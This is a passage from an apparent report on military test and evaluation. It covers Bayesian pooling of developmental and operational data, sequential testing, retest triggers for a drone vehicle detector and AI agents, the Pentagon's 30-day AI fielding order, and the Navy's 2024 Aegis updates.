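Giving a developmental score of 90% a weight of 0.2 makes the analyst less sure of the score but does not lower it. If field conditions always lower a detector's score by about ten percentage points, the developmental score is too high at any weight, and the analyst should lower it as well as discount it.

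Simulated results also need a reduced weight, even when they come from an accredited simulator, or 2,000 simulated vehicles will outweigh 20 real ones. Only the random audits from operations belong in the calculation, because the boxes that analysts accept leave out every vehicle the system missed.

### Who sets the weight, and when

DOT&E's *STAT Bayesian Guidance 3.0* tells analysts to decide which earlier information is relevant to the operational evaluation, to let the operational data change the result freely, and to check how much the result depends on their assumptions. It sets no numerical standard for any of these steps.

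The test agency is the natural choice to propose a weight, because the programme office and the contractor both want the detector to pass. The agency could write the weight into the operational test plan, which DOT&E approves for programmes on its oversight list. Sieck and Kolsti recommend recording in writing that everyone represented on the test team agreed to the prior before seeing the data, partly so that nobody can later accuse the team of adjusting it to get the result it wanted.

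Their rule still lets planners set the weight between the developmental and operational tests, when they already know that the detector scored 90% and that a larger weight will help it pass. It would be safer to fix the weight, or at least the method for choosing it, before either test.

The best basis for a number would be a record of how earlier detectors' developmental scores compared with their operational ones. Without one, planners must judge how closely the tests match. *"How Much Testing Is Enough?" 25 Years Later* (Wojton, Avery and Simpson, 2019), a review for the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit that supports DOT&E, advises analysts to compare the venues, system configurations, operators and conditions before combining anything. It also stresses how testers scored the results. In the competition to build the Joint Light Tactical Vehicle, one of three companies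 scored its own developmental failures by the criteria that the Army would use in the operational test. It could see which faults would count, and it was the only one to meet its reliability goal by the time of that test. The detector's developmental testers would likewise have to use the operational testers' rule, which counts a vehicle as present after three seconds in view.

Sieck and Kolsti want analysts to run the calculation at least twice, once with an informative prior and once with a prior that assumes almost nothing. If the two lead to different decisions, the official should conclude that the test has not collected enough data. By that standard, the detector's estimate, anywhere from 0.41 to 0.99, is a reason to stage more vehicles. If the programme can't, the official at least knows how much the decision depends on laboratory data.

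### Detecting that the phases disagree

An analyst who builds a prior from an earlier test should check whether the new data are consistent with it. *Bayesian Model Checking* (Theimer, 2022) recommends a check that George Box published in 1980. The analyst uses the prior to calculate the chance of every possible test result, then adds up the chances of all results no more likely than the observed one. A small total, say below 5%, suggests that the prior does not describe the system.

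Theimer shows how a prior that Box's check rejects can mislead an analyst who doesn't run the check. In his example, a system must succeed more than 90% of the time, and the analyst's prior counts as much as 99 successes and one failure. The system then succeeds in only 85% of 80 trials, but the calculation still gives a probability above 0.9 that it meets the requirement.

The check is less helpful for the vehicle detector. With the full developmental result as the prior, the total for 16 of 20 is about 18%, so the check raises no alarm. The total falls below 5% only if the detector finds 14 or fewer. If it had found 15 of 20, or 75%, in the operational test, the check would still have raised no alarm, and full pooling would have put the probability of meeting the requirement at 0.98. A detector whose true recall in the field was 70% would find 15 or more about 42% of the time.

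Testers could instead require positive evidence that the tests agree, as they would when comparing a simulator with live flights. The detector's two scores differ by ten points, with a 95% range from about −8 to 28. Twenty vehicles are too few to show that the tests agree to within any useful margin.

### Hierarchical models

With a power prior, someone has to choose how much to borrow, but when there are several related groups, a hierarchical model can estimate this from the data. Suppose many drone companies use the detector. Treating the companies separately gives noisy estimates for those with few vehicles, while pooling them hides real differences. A hierarchical model gives each company its own recall but assumes that all the recalls come from a common distribution, whose spread it estimates from the data. It pulls each company's estimate strongly towards the average if the companies'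 results are similar, and very little if they differ widely.

Suppose that, in the fitted model, recalls cluster around 80%, with a spread equivalent to 40 vehicles found and 10 missed. A company whose detector found five of five vehicles gets an estimate of 45/55, or 82%, instead of 100%. A company whose detector found 140 of 200 gets an estimate of 180/250, or 72%, close to its observed 70%.

The same approach can estimate how much scores usually drop from developmental to operational testing, if several systems have been through both. The detector alone gives one pair of scores, which is not enough to estimate the usual drop.

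### The Stryker studies

*Statistical Methods for Combining Information* (Dickinson, Freeman and colleagues, 2015) tries out these methods on real data from the Stryker, a wheeled armoured vehicle that the Army buys in several variants on a common chassis. The Army required a mean of 1,000 miles between system aborts, which are failures that put a vehicle out of service. In developmental tests in 2003, seven variants drove 192,793 miles with 131 aborts. In a two-week operational test, eight variants drove 66,749 miles with 68 aborts.

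The Pentagon's standard method divides miles by aborts, separately for each variant and each test. For the commander's vehicle, this gave 8,494 miles per abort in operational testing, because the six vehicles had only one abort between them. None of the six drove more than about 2,000 miles. In developmental testing, the same variant had averaged just under 2,200 miles per abort, and the Army had made no major changes between the two tests.

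Dickinson and colleagues fitted a hierarchical model in which each variant had its own reliability and a single factor described the change from developmental to operational testing. They chose vague priors so that the estimates would depend mainly on the data. The table gives miles between aborts, with 95% ranges in brackets.

| Variant | Developmental test | Operational test alone | Operational estimate from combined data |
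|---|---|---|---|
| Commander's vehicle | 2,196 | 8,494 (1,525 to 335,495) | 2,664 (1,291 to 5,346) |
| Medical evacuation | Not tested | No aborts; at least 657 | 2,529 (751 to 7,245) |
| Infantry carrier | 1,580 | 857 (616 to 1,230) | 1,302 (864 to 1,960) |
| Engineer squad vehicle | 717 | 290 (170 to 545) | 608 (344 to 1,043) |

The commander's vehicle is the best evidence for the method because its combined estimate is believable and has a far narrower range. The model also produces an estimate for the medical variant, which never broke down, by using data from the seven related variants.

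Soldiers had 35 aborts in the infantry carrier, which is a fair amount of data. The operational test alone put the carrier below the 1,000-mile requirement, but the combined estimate puts it above. The engineer vehicle fell far short of the requirement in the operational test, yet the top of its combined range just reaches 1,000 miles. Some of the difference arises because Dickinson and colleagues replaced the standard exponential distribution of failures with the more flexible Weibull distribution. The rest comes from borrowing developmental data through a single factor, which put operational reliability at 83% of developmental reliability for every variant. Dividing miles by aborts gives about 40% for the engineer vehicle and 54% for the infantry carrier, so the shared factor raises the estimates for the variants whose reliability dropped most in the field.

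Dickinson and colleagues call the combined estimates more accurate as well as more precise. Their tables show the gain in precision, but they did not compare the estimates with the record of Strykers in service, which they would have needed to do to establish accuracy.

In *Improving Reliability Estimates with Bayesian Hierarchical Models*, Fronczyk, Dickinson and Freeman describe a version of the Stryker model that rules out any improvement between the two tests. They also present a hypothetical family of four combat vehicles that goes through three test phases, with repairs between them. Their model finds steady growth in reliability for all four vehicles, while the standard method finds growth in only two. But the model assumes that repairs never make reliability worse, so the growth comes partly from that assumption. They acknowledge this and call for more work on how much the results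 depend on such assumptions.

*A Comparison of Bayesian Methods for Integrated Test and Evaluation* (Krometis, Provost and colleagues, 2025) applies several Bayesian methods to the Stryker data and measures how much each assumption changes the results. It concludes that the methods are promising but that testers must be able to justify their assumptions. *A Framework for Using Priors in a Continuum of Testing* (Sieck, Krometis and Thorsen, 2024), which also uses the Stryker as its example, works out which kinds of prior suit which phase, starting with priors that carry almost no information. Much of the published American case for combining test phases therefore rests on 2003 tests of one vehicle family, whose hardware failures are easy to count. IDA has done similar work on the Joint Light Tactical Vehicle, but a detector that misses lorries in snow poses a different sort of problem from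 hardware failure.

Use in ordinary programmes has been patchy. Wojton and colleagues judged progress on pooling data since 1994 to be substantial but warned that without leadership there would be only "pockets of excellence". Fronczyk and colleagues found that nearly every published reliability analysis of a major weapon used data from only the last test phase. An earlier note in the journal *Statistical Science*, *Comment* (2006), reports that the British defence company QinetiQ was routinely using a hierarchical model to assess military vehicles from procurement through to operational use, updating it after prototype tests, system trials and pre-production tests.

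### Stopping a test early

Testers usually fix the number of trials in advance, which can waste time and money when the answer is obvious early. The US Navy had this problem when testing ammunition during the Second World War. Abraham Wald, a mathematician in a wartime research group at Columbia University, worked out a solution in 1943 and published the theory in 1945.

After every trial, Wald's sequential probability ratio test updates the ratio of how likely the results so far would be under two possibilities. Suppose planners call a vehicle detector good if its recall is 85% and bad if it is 70%, and will accept a 5% chance of passing a bad detector and a 5% chance of failing a good one. The ratio starts at 1. Each vehicle found multiplies it by 0.85/0.70, or about 1.21, and each miss multiplies it by 0.15/0.30, or 0.5. The detector passes when the ratio reaches 0.95/0.05, or 19, and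 fails when it drops to 1/19. Otherwise the testers stage another vehicle.

Finding 16 vehicles in a row would pass the detector, and missing five in a row would fail it. After 16 found and four missed, in any order that had not already ended the test, the ratio is about 1.4 and testing continues. A fixed test with the same risks needs about 80 vehicles, while Wald's test needs an average of about 45 for a good detector and about 40 for a bad one. If the true recall lies between the two values, the test can run well past 80 vehicles, so planners should also set a maximum number of trials. Vehicles in a convoy still do not count as separate trials.

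According to a 2022 case study in IDA's Test Science Research Document Library, sequential testing started in ballistics and is now widely used in other fields, but the Pentagon underuses it. Newer methods also help testers choose what to test next. *Adaptive Test & Evaluation via Bayesian Decision Theory* (Ferry, Crookston and Ahmed, 2024) describes software that updates what testers know as results arrive and helps them assess how further testing could refine that knowledge.

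### The cost of looking repeatedly

Unlike ordinary tests, Wald's limits allow for checking the results after every trial. This matters because anyone monitoring a system in service will check many times. Suppose each monthly check has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a detector that is working properly. Over a year of independent checks, each on fresh data, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. If the testers instead recalculate a cumulative total each month, the results overlap and the chance is roughly 20%, still four times the intended 5%.

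The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the allowed risk of a false alarm by the number of checks. For a 5% risk over the year, each monthly check may have a false-alarm chance of only 0.42%. The correction makes each check less sensitive. Suppose labellers audit 200 vehicles a month and a detector that is working properly finds 85% of them. An uncorrected check raises the alarm if the detector finds 161 or fewer, and a corrected check if it finds 155 or fewer. If recall then dropped to 75%, the uncorrected check would catch the drop in the first month about 97% of the time, and the corrected check about 81%. For a detector that guides supply convoys, the commander may reasonably prefer the uncorrected check despite its extra false alarms, but the programme should then budget for the designed tests that those alarms trigger.

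Sieck and Kolsti say that under a Bayesian approach interim results can become final results at any point, once testers have collected enough information. If the prior fairly describes detectors of this kind, the posterior probability does mean the same thing whenever testers stop. But a decision authority also cares how often bad detectors pass, and checking the results often makes that more likely. With a uniform prior and a rule to stop once the probability that recall is at least 80% reaches 0.95, a detector that finds its first 13 vehicles passes. A detector with a true recall of 75% would do so about once in 42 attempts, and if it didn't, nearly every later vehicle would give it another chance to pass.

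It would also be recorded as having found 100% of its vehicles. *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026) warns about such inflated estimates. It recommends using simulation to plan a maximum sample size, because if the maximum is too low, the only tests that stop are those in which luck produced a strong result. Its threshold for the Bayes factor, which measures how much better the data fit one hypothesis than another, is 1 divided by the allowed risk. For a 5% risk the threshold is 20, close to Wald's 19. *Bayesian sequential analysis of adverse events with binary data* (2025) describes a similar procedure for medical data, which sets boundaries for accepting and rejecting at each look at the data and attaches an error probability to each decision.

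### When nothing has failed

Some tests end without a single failure, as when the detector never freezes the analyst's video. If each flight has a chance *p* of a freeze, the chance of *n* flights without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest freeze rate still reasonably consistent with the result, testers set this chance equal to 5%. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

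This is the rule of three, which is why the detector's planners needed 300 clean flights to claim fewer than one freeze in 100. The approximation is good except in very small tests. After 20 clean flights, it gives 15%, while the exact figure is 14%.

The rule of three also works for distances. The Stryker's medical variant drove 1,967 miles without an abort. A third of that is about 656 miles, which is within a mile of the lower limit that Dickinson and colleagues give for miles between aborts. By the same rule, the Army would have had to drive about 3,000 miles without an abort to demonstrate 1,000 miles between aborts.

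A single freeze changes the result considerably. With one in 300 flights, the upper limit rises from 1% to about 1.6%.

### Objections to borrowing

Critics of Bayesian methods usually object that the prior is subjective, so an analyst can choose one that guarantees a pass, as Theimer's 99-to-one prior shows. One reply is that earlier test results are information, and that including them in the calculation is more open than letting them influence an official informally. *considering some anti bayesian arguments in the context of fda draft guidance* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, approves of the FDA's description of the prior as pre-study information and adds that conventional trials already use such information to set their sample sizes. Leaving the developmental test out is also a judgement, equivalent to giving it a weight of zero.

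Assessors who cannot agree on a prior can also use conservative Bayesian inference, which *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) describes. The method requires them to state only beliefs they can defend, and then supports the most pessimistic claim that the evidence allows.

Incentives are harder to deal with. A strong prior saves money because it lets planners justify a smaller operational test, as IDA found in its own 2023 case study of this kind of planning. But a small test has little power to contradict the prior that justified it, so the programme office benefits from both the savings and the weaker check on the prior. Two rules would limit the damage. The test report could always give the operational result alone beside the combined one, and planners could cap the borrowed data at the size of the operational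 sample. For the detector, that cap gives a weight of 0.2. Neither rule helps if the operational test is tiny to begin with, which is another reason the programme office should not set its size.

For AI, the strongest objection to borrowing earlier data is that the data may describe a different system. Stryker testers could borrow it because the vehicles hardly changed between the two tests. The detector's contractor might retrain it between tests, and the 90 of 100 would then describe the old model. Sieck and colleagues would revise the prior whenever testers learn that a system has changed significantly. With software, testers can do better by running the new version on the footage of the same 100 vehicles and using that score instead. The score gets a weight of zero if the contractor has trained on that footage.

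## Deciding what to retest when the model or its setting changes

The vehicle detector's test results can go out of date when the model is retrained, or through drift even if the software hasn't changed, as when the drone company moves into snow. Planners can allow for both by giving each result an expiry, a date or event after which nobody may rely on it without a fresh check.

A test result's expiry date should depend on how fast performance tends to fall. Suppose a detector passed its operational test at 85%, five points above its requirement, and earlier detectors lost about a point a month as the enemy adapted. The margin would last about five months, so the result should probably expire after three or four. Planners can more easily list the events that should trigger a retest, such as a new model, a new camera or the first snow.

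### Tracing a change to the claims it affects

When something changes, evaluators first classify the change and find the claims that depend on it. They then choose the cheapest retest that could show one of those claims to be false, release the change in stages, and keep the old version ready. For the detector, the first three steps might look like this:

| What changes | Example | Claims it touches | Retest |
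|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The contractor retrains the detector | Recall and false boxes; video freezes, if the new model needs more computing power | Old and new versions on the same withheld footage |
| Data | Labellers start counting half-hidden vehicles as present | Every comparison with an earlier score | Relabel the old footage by the new rule and score it again |
| Software around the model | A new radio program compresses the video harder | Recall; simulated results that used the old compression | Replay original video through the new program |
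| Sensor | A mechanic fits a different camera | Recall and false boxes in all conditions | New flights over logged vehicles |
| Mission | Headquarters wants to clear roads using the boxes | A new claim about missed armoured carriers | A designed test of that use, which stays forbidden until then |
| Enemy | Lorries start travelling under a new kind of net | Recall against hidden vehicles | A random audit, then staged encounters with the new nets |

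Release notes and mechanics' work orders will record most changes to the equipment, but not a new mission or a new kind of net. The programme therefore needs a named person to ask the company about those changes, perhaps every month.

A model that runs on a vendor's servers can also change without the unit noticing. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026) directs agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can materially modify an AI system the forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Evaluators would then at least know about a material change and could classify it.

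Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a preprint dated November, proposes a more formal way to do the tracing, called an Evidence Validity Register. Each entry holds a claim, the test that supports it, the exact configuration tested, an owner, a review date and sometimes a fixed expiry. It also lists the parts of the system on which the result depends, and how heavily. When a part changes, the evaluators look up what to do:

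| How far the result depends on the part | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critically | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Moderately | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Slightly | No effect | No effect | Review |

In a review, a person confirms that the result still holds. A result marked for retest can support the existing permission to use the system until a stated deadline, but it cannot support a wider permission. If a result becomes invalid, the claim it supported becomes unresolved again. Permission cannot outlast the evidence it depends on. An entry that lists no dependencies needs a retest after any change bigger than a patch.

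A major retraining of the detector would invalidate its recall result, which depends critically on the model. The record of how quickly a soldier can reinstall the old version would need only a review. Retesting selectively takes much less work than repeating every test and is safer than not retesting at all.

Srivastava, an independent researcher, has applied the register only to an invented customer-service agent that issues refunds, and states that nobody has validated any part of the method. Someone also has to decide whether a change is minor, and the contractor has a reason to say that it is. With a neural network, even an honest engineer may not know, because a short retraining can change which vehicles the model finds. Srivastava also does not address the cumulative effect of many small patches. Twelve monthly patches that each lowered recall by half a percentage point would take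 the detector from 85% to 79%, and a reviewer might reasonably accept every one of them. A programme could prevent this by comparing each release with both the previous release and the version that passed the operational test.

### When nobody declares a change

The register also relies on someone reporting each change, but an AI agent can change even when there is nothing to report. Agents are systems, often built on language models, that pursue a goal through many steps. They use other software as tools and may keep a memory of earlier work.

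Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, a preprint from August, reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found eight assumptions behind them, which they sort into four groups:

- **The system can be specified.** Testers can put bounds on what it might do, list its inputs, and list the other systems it will connect to.
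- **It is stable.** Repeated trials sample the same process, the objective stays fixed, and results hold until somebody declares a change.
- **It can be understood from its parts.** A component that testers examined alone behaves much the same inside the whole.
- **A person can supervise it.** The operator understands what it is doing and has the authority and time to step in.

Richard and colleagues argue that agents weaken all eight. In one of their scenarios, an agent maintains a picture of shipping from one watch to the next. It passes on its earlier guesses along with the sightings, without marking which is which, and both affect what it does next. After a month it may behave quite differently from the agent that testers examined, although the version number is the same and no rule requires a retest. Wiping its memory would restore the tested system, but would also erase the continuous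 picture the agent is there to maintain.

They propose gathering some of the evidence in service, which makes the decision to field a system "a continuing act". Instead of approving the system once, the official would attach an expiry condition and a responsible person to each remaining doubt. They also describe keeping a frozen copy of the agent that testers certified and periodically running it on a sample of the live inputs. If the fielded agent starts to answer differently from the copy, its accumulated memory is a likely cause.

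Many agents give different answers to the same question, so evaluators would first need to know how often two runs of the frozen copy differ. If they differ on 16 of 200 inputs, and the fielded agent differs from the copy on 20, the four extra differences are little evidence that the fielded agent has changed.

Richard and colleagues inferred these problems from how agents work and how test methods are described, not from operational tests. Many of the remedies they discuss are recent proposals that nobody has tried in military command. They also don't specify how much change in behaviour should trigger a retest or a withdrawal, the threshold an evaluator would most want to know. Their review excludes narrower machine learning such as the vehicle detector, but the detector's move into snow shows that its test results can stop holding before anybody declares a change.

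### What each kind of check misses

A regression test repeats earlier tests on a new version to see whether anything that used to work has stopped working. In *The Pentagon’s Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma*, Schmidt, Guertin and Robert point out that every fix needs a regression test, and that testers find it harder to keep up as releases speed up.

A higher total can hide new failures, as it did with the armoured carriers. Suppose the old detector finds 340 of 400 vehicles and the new one finds 345. The new one may have found 30 that the old one missed and missed 25 that the old one found. A split of 30 to 25 could easily arise by chance, so testers cannot conclude that the new version is better. They should still examine the 25 new misses. If most of those vehicles were at the edge of a wood, the retraining has probably made the detector worse there.

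A regression test misses whatever the old footage leaves out, such as snow or a net that the enemy began using last week.

Silent running, often called shadow testing, uses current video instead. The ground station runs both versions on the video from each flight, but the analysts see only the old version's boxes. Labellers then check the places where the two versions disagree. Suppose both versions find the same 900 vehicles, the old one alone finds another 60, and the new one alone finds another 100. The new version finds 40 more vehicles, and the labellers examine only a small part of the video to establish this.

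They still don't know whether either version meets the 80% requirement, because comparing the two doesn't reveal vehicles that both missed. If both missed 140 vehicles, the old version found 80% and the new one 83%. If both missed 340, the old version found 69% and the new one 71%. Only a random audit can distinguish these cases. Like replay, silent running doesn't show how analysts react to the new boxes, and running two models at once may slow the ground station enough to cause faults.

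Drift alarms detect signs that conditions have changed since the last test. They might track the brightness of the video, the number of boxes per hour or the model's average confidence. They can flag snow on the first morning, before anyone has labelled a frame. But they may also go off when the detector is still working well, and fail to go off when the enemy adopts nets that hardly change the picture. A fall in boxes per hour could mean that the detector is missing lorries or that the lorries have left.

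Slow decline is harder to catch. Suppose recall falls by one point a month, and an alarm goes off if the latest monthly audit is five points below the average of the previous three. The gap is always two points, so the alarm never sounds, even after recall has dropped from 85% to 73% in a year. Richard and colleagues describe the same problem with alarms whose baselines update themselves, and recommend pairing them with a fixed reference. For the detector, the 80% requirement can serve as that reference.

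Evaluators sometimes have to reset the baseline. If the company gets a sharper camera, alarms set for the old one may keep sounding until someone records what normal video now looks like. But the new baseline will also treat any existing fault as normal, such as a detector that was already missing lorries under nets. Evaluators should therefore re-baseline only after a designed test or a random audit has shown that the system still meets its requirements, and they should keep the old baseline on file.

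### Three thousand clean flights for every release

Frequent updates are hard to test for rare, serious failures. Suppose the company needs to know that the detector freezes the analyst's video on fewer than one flight in 1,000. For 95% confidence, that takes 2,995 flights without a freeze, or about 3,000 by the rule of three. If the contractor moved from a release every six months to one every month, and each release had to be tested from scratch, testers would need about 36,000 flights a year, while a busy company flies about 3,000.

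The programme can avoid most of this if old flights still count. They clearly count when the change cannot affect the failure. If the contractor changes only the wording of the user manual, for example, the 2,995 flights still count. They may not count for a new model, which may use more memory and freeze a ground station that the old model never froze.

Between these cases, planners might give the old flights a reduced weight, as analysts do with developmental data. If each old flight counts as nine-tenths of a new one, the 2,995 count as about 2,695, and each release needs only 300 more. That comes to 3,600 a year after the first release, which may be manageable, but 300 flights are too few to reliably catch a fault introduced by an update. For example, if an update makes the video freeze on one flight in 500, twice the permitted rate, there is a 55% chance (0.998³⁰⁰) that none of the 300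 flights will show the fault. The old flights provide no evidence about a fault introduced after they took place, so planners would need a separate reason to think the update introduced none before giving those flights a high weight.

Replaying recorded flights is often better. A hundred ground stations running the actual new version could replay 3,000 one-hour flights in 30 hours. The result would hold for flights like the recorded ones, provided the contractor had not tuned the software to those recordings. Replay would not catch a freeze that happens only when the analyst presses two buttons at once, unless the recording includes the button presses and the test reproduces them.

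The programme could also move the serious claim to a part that rarely changes, such as a small separate program that monitors the detector and restores the plain video if it stalls. The analyst then loses the picture only if the detector stalls and the monitor also fails. If the detector stalls on fewer than one flight in 100, and the monitor fails in fewer than one stall in ten, the combined rate is below one in 1,000. To support both limits, with 95% confidence in the combined rate, testers need 368 flights without a stall and 36 forced stalls after which the monitor restores the video. That is about 400 tests instead of 2,995.

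When the contractor retrains the detector, testers can reuse the results of the 36 forced stalls if the watcher has not changed and the new model stalls in much the same way. Testers have to force the stalls on the real ground station because a fault that stops the detector, such as full memory, might also stop the watcher, and testing each program separately would not reveal that.

### Releasing in stages and going back

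Even a careful retest will miss some faults, so a programme should expose few units to them at first. One company might get the new detector, then five, then everyone, with a named official deciding whether to proceed at each step. The steps should depend on the number of flights rather than the time elapsed, since two weeks of bad weather may allow only five flights. A fault that occurs on one flight in 100 has a 39% chance of appearing at least once in 50 flights and a 95% chance in 300.

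At 3,000 flights a year, a single company needs about five weeks to fly 300, so the next monthly release would arrive before the first stage was over. Ten companies could finish in four days, but then all ten would have the fault. A programme on a monthly schedule therefore has to skip releases or accept larger first stages. The first company should also not be the one with the easiest ground, though a commander who wants the release to go well may be inclined to choose it.

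Reversing an update requires more than a stored copy of the old software. The old version may not work with a new camera or read files that the new version has saved. It may contain a security hole that the update closed, or the enemy may have learned to beat it. The programme should test the rollback each time it tests a release, and decide beforehand what would trigger one, for example two software freezes in the first 100 flights.

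An agent with a memory is harder to roll back. Richard and colleagues explain that restoring an earlier state discards what the agent has learned since, and that a mistaken belief may already have spread to other agents and summaries. Someone would have to trace and correct those copies while the operation continued.

### Thirty days to field a frontier model

In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered the department to deploy commercial AI much faster. His strategy memorandum (Department of War, 2026) directs the chief digital and AI office to set up a cadence with vendors that "enables the latest models to be deployed within 30 days of public release". The department must make this ability a primary criterion when it buys models in the future. The memorandum also lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to remove, and creates a monthly board that can waive requirements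 not set by statute.

The order sets out what vendors must make possible, so it does not require every unit to switch models within 30 days. A programme could receive a new model on time and keep using the old one until testing finished. But Hegseth wrote that the department cannot work with models that are "months or years old", which makes it awkward to keep one as a fallback. The board cannot waive the operational test that the law requires for major programmes, but it could presumably waive the department's rules on independent test data, because those are in a manual. That manual excludes generative AI anyway.

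Thirty days is enough for some tests. Suppose headquarters uses a language model to summarise the detector's reports, and wants to know that fewer than one summary in 1,000 mentions a vehicle that is not there. Testers need 2,995 summaries without that error. If a person takes ten minutes to check each one, that is about 500 hours, or three people for a month. Testing fifty such claims in a month would take more than 150 people. Most evidence about one model does not carry over to the next, so testers would have to repeat this work for each new model. They could keep up only if they had written the test cases and scoring rules before the model came out, and could score most answers automatically.

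The Pentagon has sought a tool for this. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that on 11 March 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit asked industry for an "evaluation harness", reusable software that connects to any vendor's model, runs a set of tests and reports the scores. Proposals for the project, called Mystic Depot, were due by 24 March. According to the defence journalist Peck, the unit wanted the harness to simulate poor networks, attack the models automatically, and compare people working alone, AI working alone and the two together. ExecutiveGov adds that vendors also had to offer methods for writing benchmarks (standard sets of scored tasks) that resist gaming and work at every classification level up to top secret.

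A harness could run the same regression tests on each new model within hours. Comparing people with and without AI would still require human participants, and someone also has to write the tasks. CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation* reports that only about 2% of benchmarks relate to defence, most of them covering text-based cyberattacks and biosecurity, and finds no active repository for military work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* reports that the Pentagon has no standard, enforceable safety benchmarks for AI. Tasks that the department reuses every month will also lose their value, as the detector's withheld footage does.

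Trump's June memorandum orders rapid onboarding of the most advanced models from several vendors, but it also gives officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security, including methods for sustaining systems in use. That deadline falls by the end of October 2026, nine months after the 30-day order.

### The Aegis updates of 2024

The Navy has shown that it can change software quickly on ships in combat and still test the changes first. Aegis is the combat system that links the radars and weapons of American destroyers and cruisers. After the destroyer Carney shot down three cruise missiles launched from Yemen in October 2023, the Navy's centre for surface warfare tactics set up a round-the-clock watch to support ships in the Red Sea. According to Navy Times (2024), crews sent in their accounts of each engagement and the recorded radar and combat-system data.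 Navy laboratories, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory and the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, then studied the records.

Some of the answers were new tactics or radar settings, which needed no new software. When the team did change Aegis, it used a process called Speed to Capability, which lets the Navy field small changes without waiting for the next major version. The Abraham Lincoln carrier strike group tested the changes before the Navy sent them to ships in the Middle East. The group's training drew heavily on the Red Sea engagements, so sailors tried the software against something close to the current threat.

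Part of the speed came from the Navy's earlier work to separate the Aegis software from its special-purpose computers so that it could run on ordinary servers. The destroyer Winston S. Churchill began operating this way in July 2023, according to NAVSEA, the command that builds and maintains the Navy's ships. By December, the Navy had sent that ship an update over the air, C4ISRNET (2023) reported. It had also completed one update in days and expected to cut that to hours. In January 2025, the commander of Naval Surface Forces confirmed that ships had used the feedback loop 55 times in 15 months, or about once every eight days, according to Defense Daily's *Red Sea Analysis Loop Proves Importance Of Navy Updates Via Over-The-Air Networks* (2025). That count includes changes to tactics as well as software.

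Rear Admiral Wilson Marks, who led the tactics centre, said the software changes had brought "a significant increase in capability", but he gave no figures and would not describe the changes, citing security. Ships that shot down drones after an update might have done so with the earlier software. He also did not explain how a ship would return to that software.

The independent testers were well behind. In its annual report for fiscal 2023, DOT&E warned that testing might be inadequate because the Aegis programme had no approved master test plan. DOT&E approved one in September 2024, six months after Marks described the updates. *Aegis Modernization Program*, the following year's entry, covers the larger software packages but not the Red Sea changes. DOT&E still had too little data to say whether the current series was effective, and it continued to see software stability problems in the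 display system and the main radar.

The plan approved in September 2024 did not cover the newest package, Capability Package 24. DOT&E asked the Navy to submit an update in fiscal 2025. In its next report, DOT&E said the Navy expected to submit the update and a new test plan in fiscal 2026.

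## Testing again after fielding: follow-on tests and early fielding reports

The American services were retesting fielded equipment long before Collins and Senechal proposed the continuum. Their main method is the follow-on operational test, done on a system that units already have. The Department of Defense calls for one after much the same events that would make the vehicle detector's results expire, and testers also use it to check repairs. Separate procedures cover equipment that troops need urgently and systems that reach troops before their main test.

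### Who tests, and whether anyone must act

| Procedure | Trigger | Who does it | What it reports | Must anyone act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-on operational test | A changed system, mission, setting or threat, or a visible decline | The service test agency, under a plan that DOT&E approves for programmes on its list | Whether the system, as it now stands, works in its missions | No; the report makes recommendations |
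| Verification of corrections | The programme says it has fixed a fault | Usually the same agency, as part of a follow-on test | Which faults are gone, partly gone or still there | No; the programme keeps tracking open faults |
| Early fielding report | Officials decide to use a major system, or release money to buy it, before the full-rate decision | DOT&E, from the testing done so far | Whether the testing was adequate and the tested items work | No; the law requires only the report |
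| Post-deployment assessment | Troops receive urgently needed equipment | Operational and live-fire testers | How the equipment performs in use | Officials must decide what becomes of the equipment, but not in line with the findings |

All four procedures are weakest in the last column. The programme manager has to keep a list of deficiencies and review it at regular meetings, but can do so for years without fixing much. The legal check before full-rate production applies to the initial operational test, so by the time a follow-on test gives a bad result, the Pentagon has usually committed most of the money and the testers have less leverage.

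Congress added the requirement for early fielding reports to the U.S. Code in 2006. DOT&E must report to the Secretary and Congress "as soon as practicable" after the decision to use a system, so troops may have the equipment before anyone reads the report. In fiscal 2014, DOT&E prepared five early fielding reports, almost as many as its six reports on initial operational tests, and five reports on follow-on tests.

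The Navy declared the MQ-4C Triton, a large surveillance drone, ready for operations in August 2023, before its initial operational test. The Pentagon's Inspector General later concluded in *Audit of the Navy's Management of the MQ-4C Triton Unmanned Aircraft Program* (DoD OIG, 2025) that the drone's deficiencies could prevent it from accomplishing missions. According to the audit, as quoted by Breaking Defense, the Navy knew about the deficiencies and judged that the fleet would benefit anyway. That may have been reasonable, since a flawed drone can be better than none, but the Navy made the judgement without the evidence that an initial operational test would have supplied.

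The Pentagon has a separate purchasing route for urgent equipment that it can field in less than two years. This equipment does not normally go through follow-on tests. Testers may instead run a short operational assessment, which some services call a quick reaction test, before the equipment goes out. This assessment covers only the theatre and use that the troops intend. The programme must also schedule a post-deployment assessment, collect users' feedback and plan how to correct faults. If the vehicle detector went out this way to one company in a dry valley, the assessment would not show how well it works in the mountains, and the programme would need new evidence before sending it to a second company there.

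### The P-8A patrol aircraft

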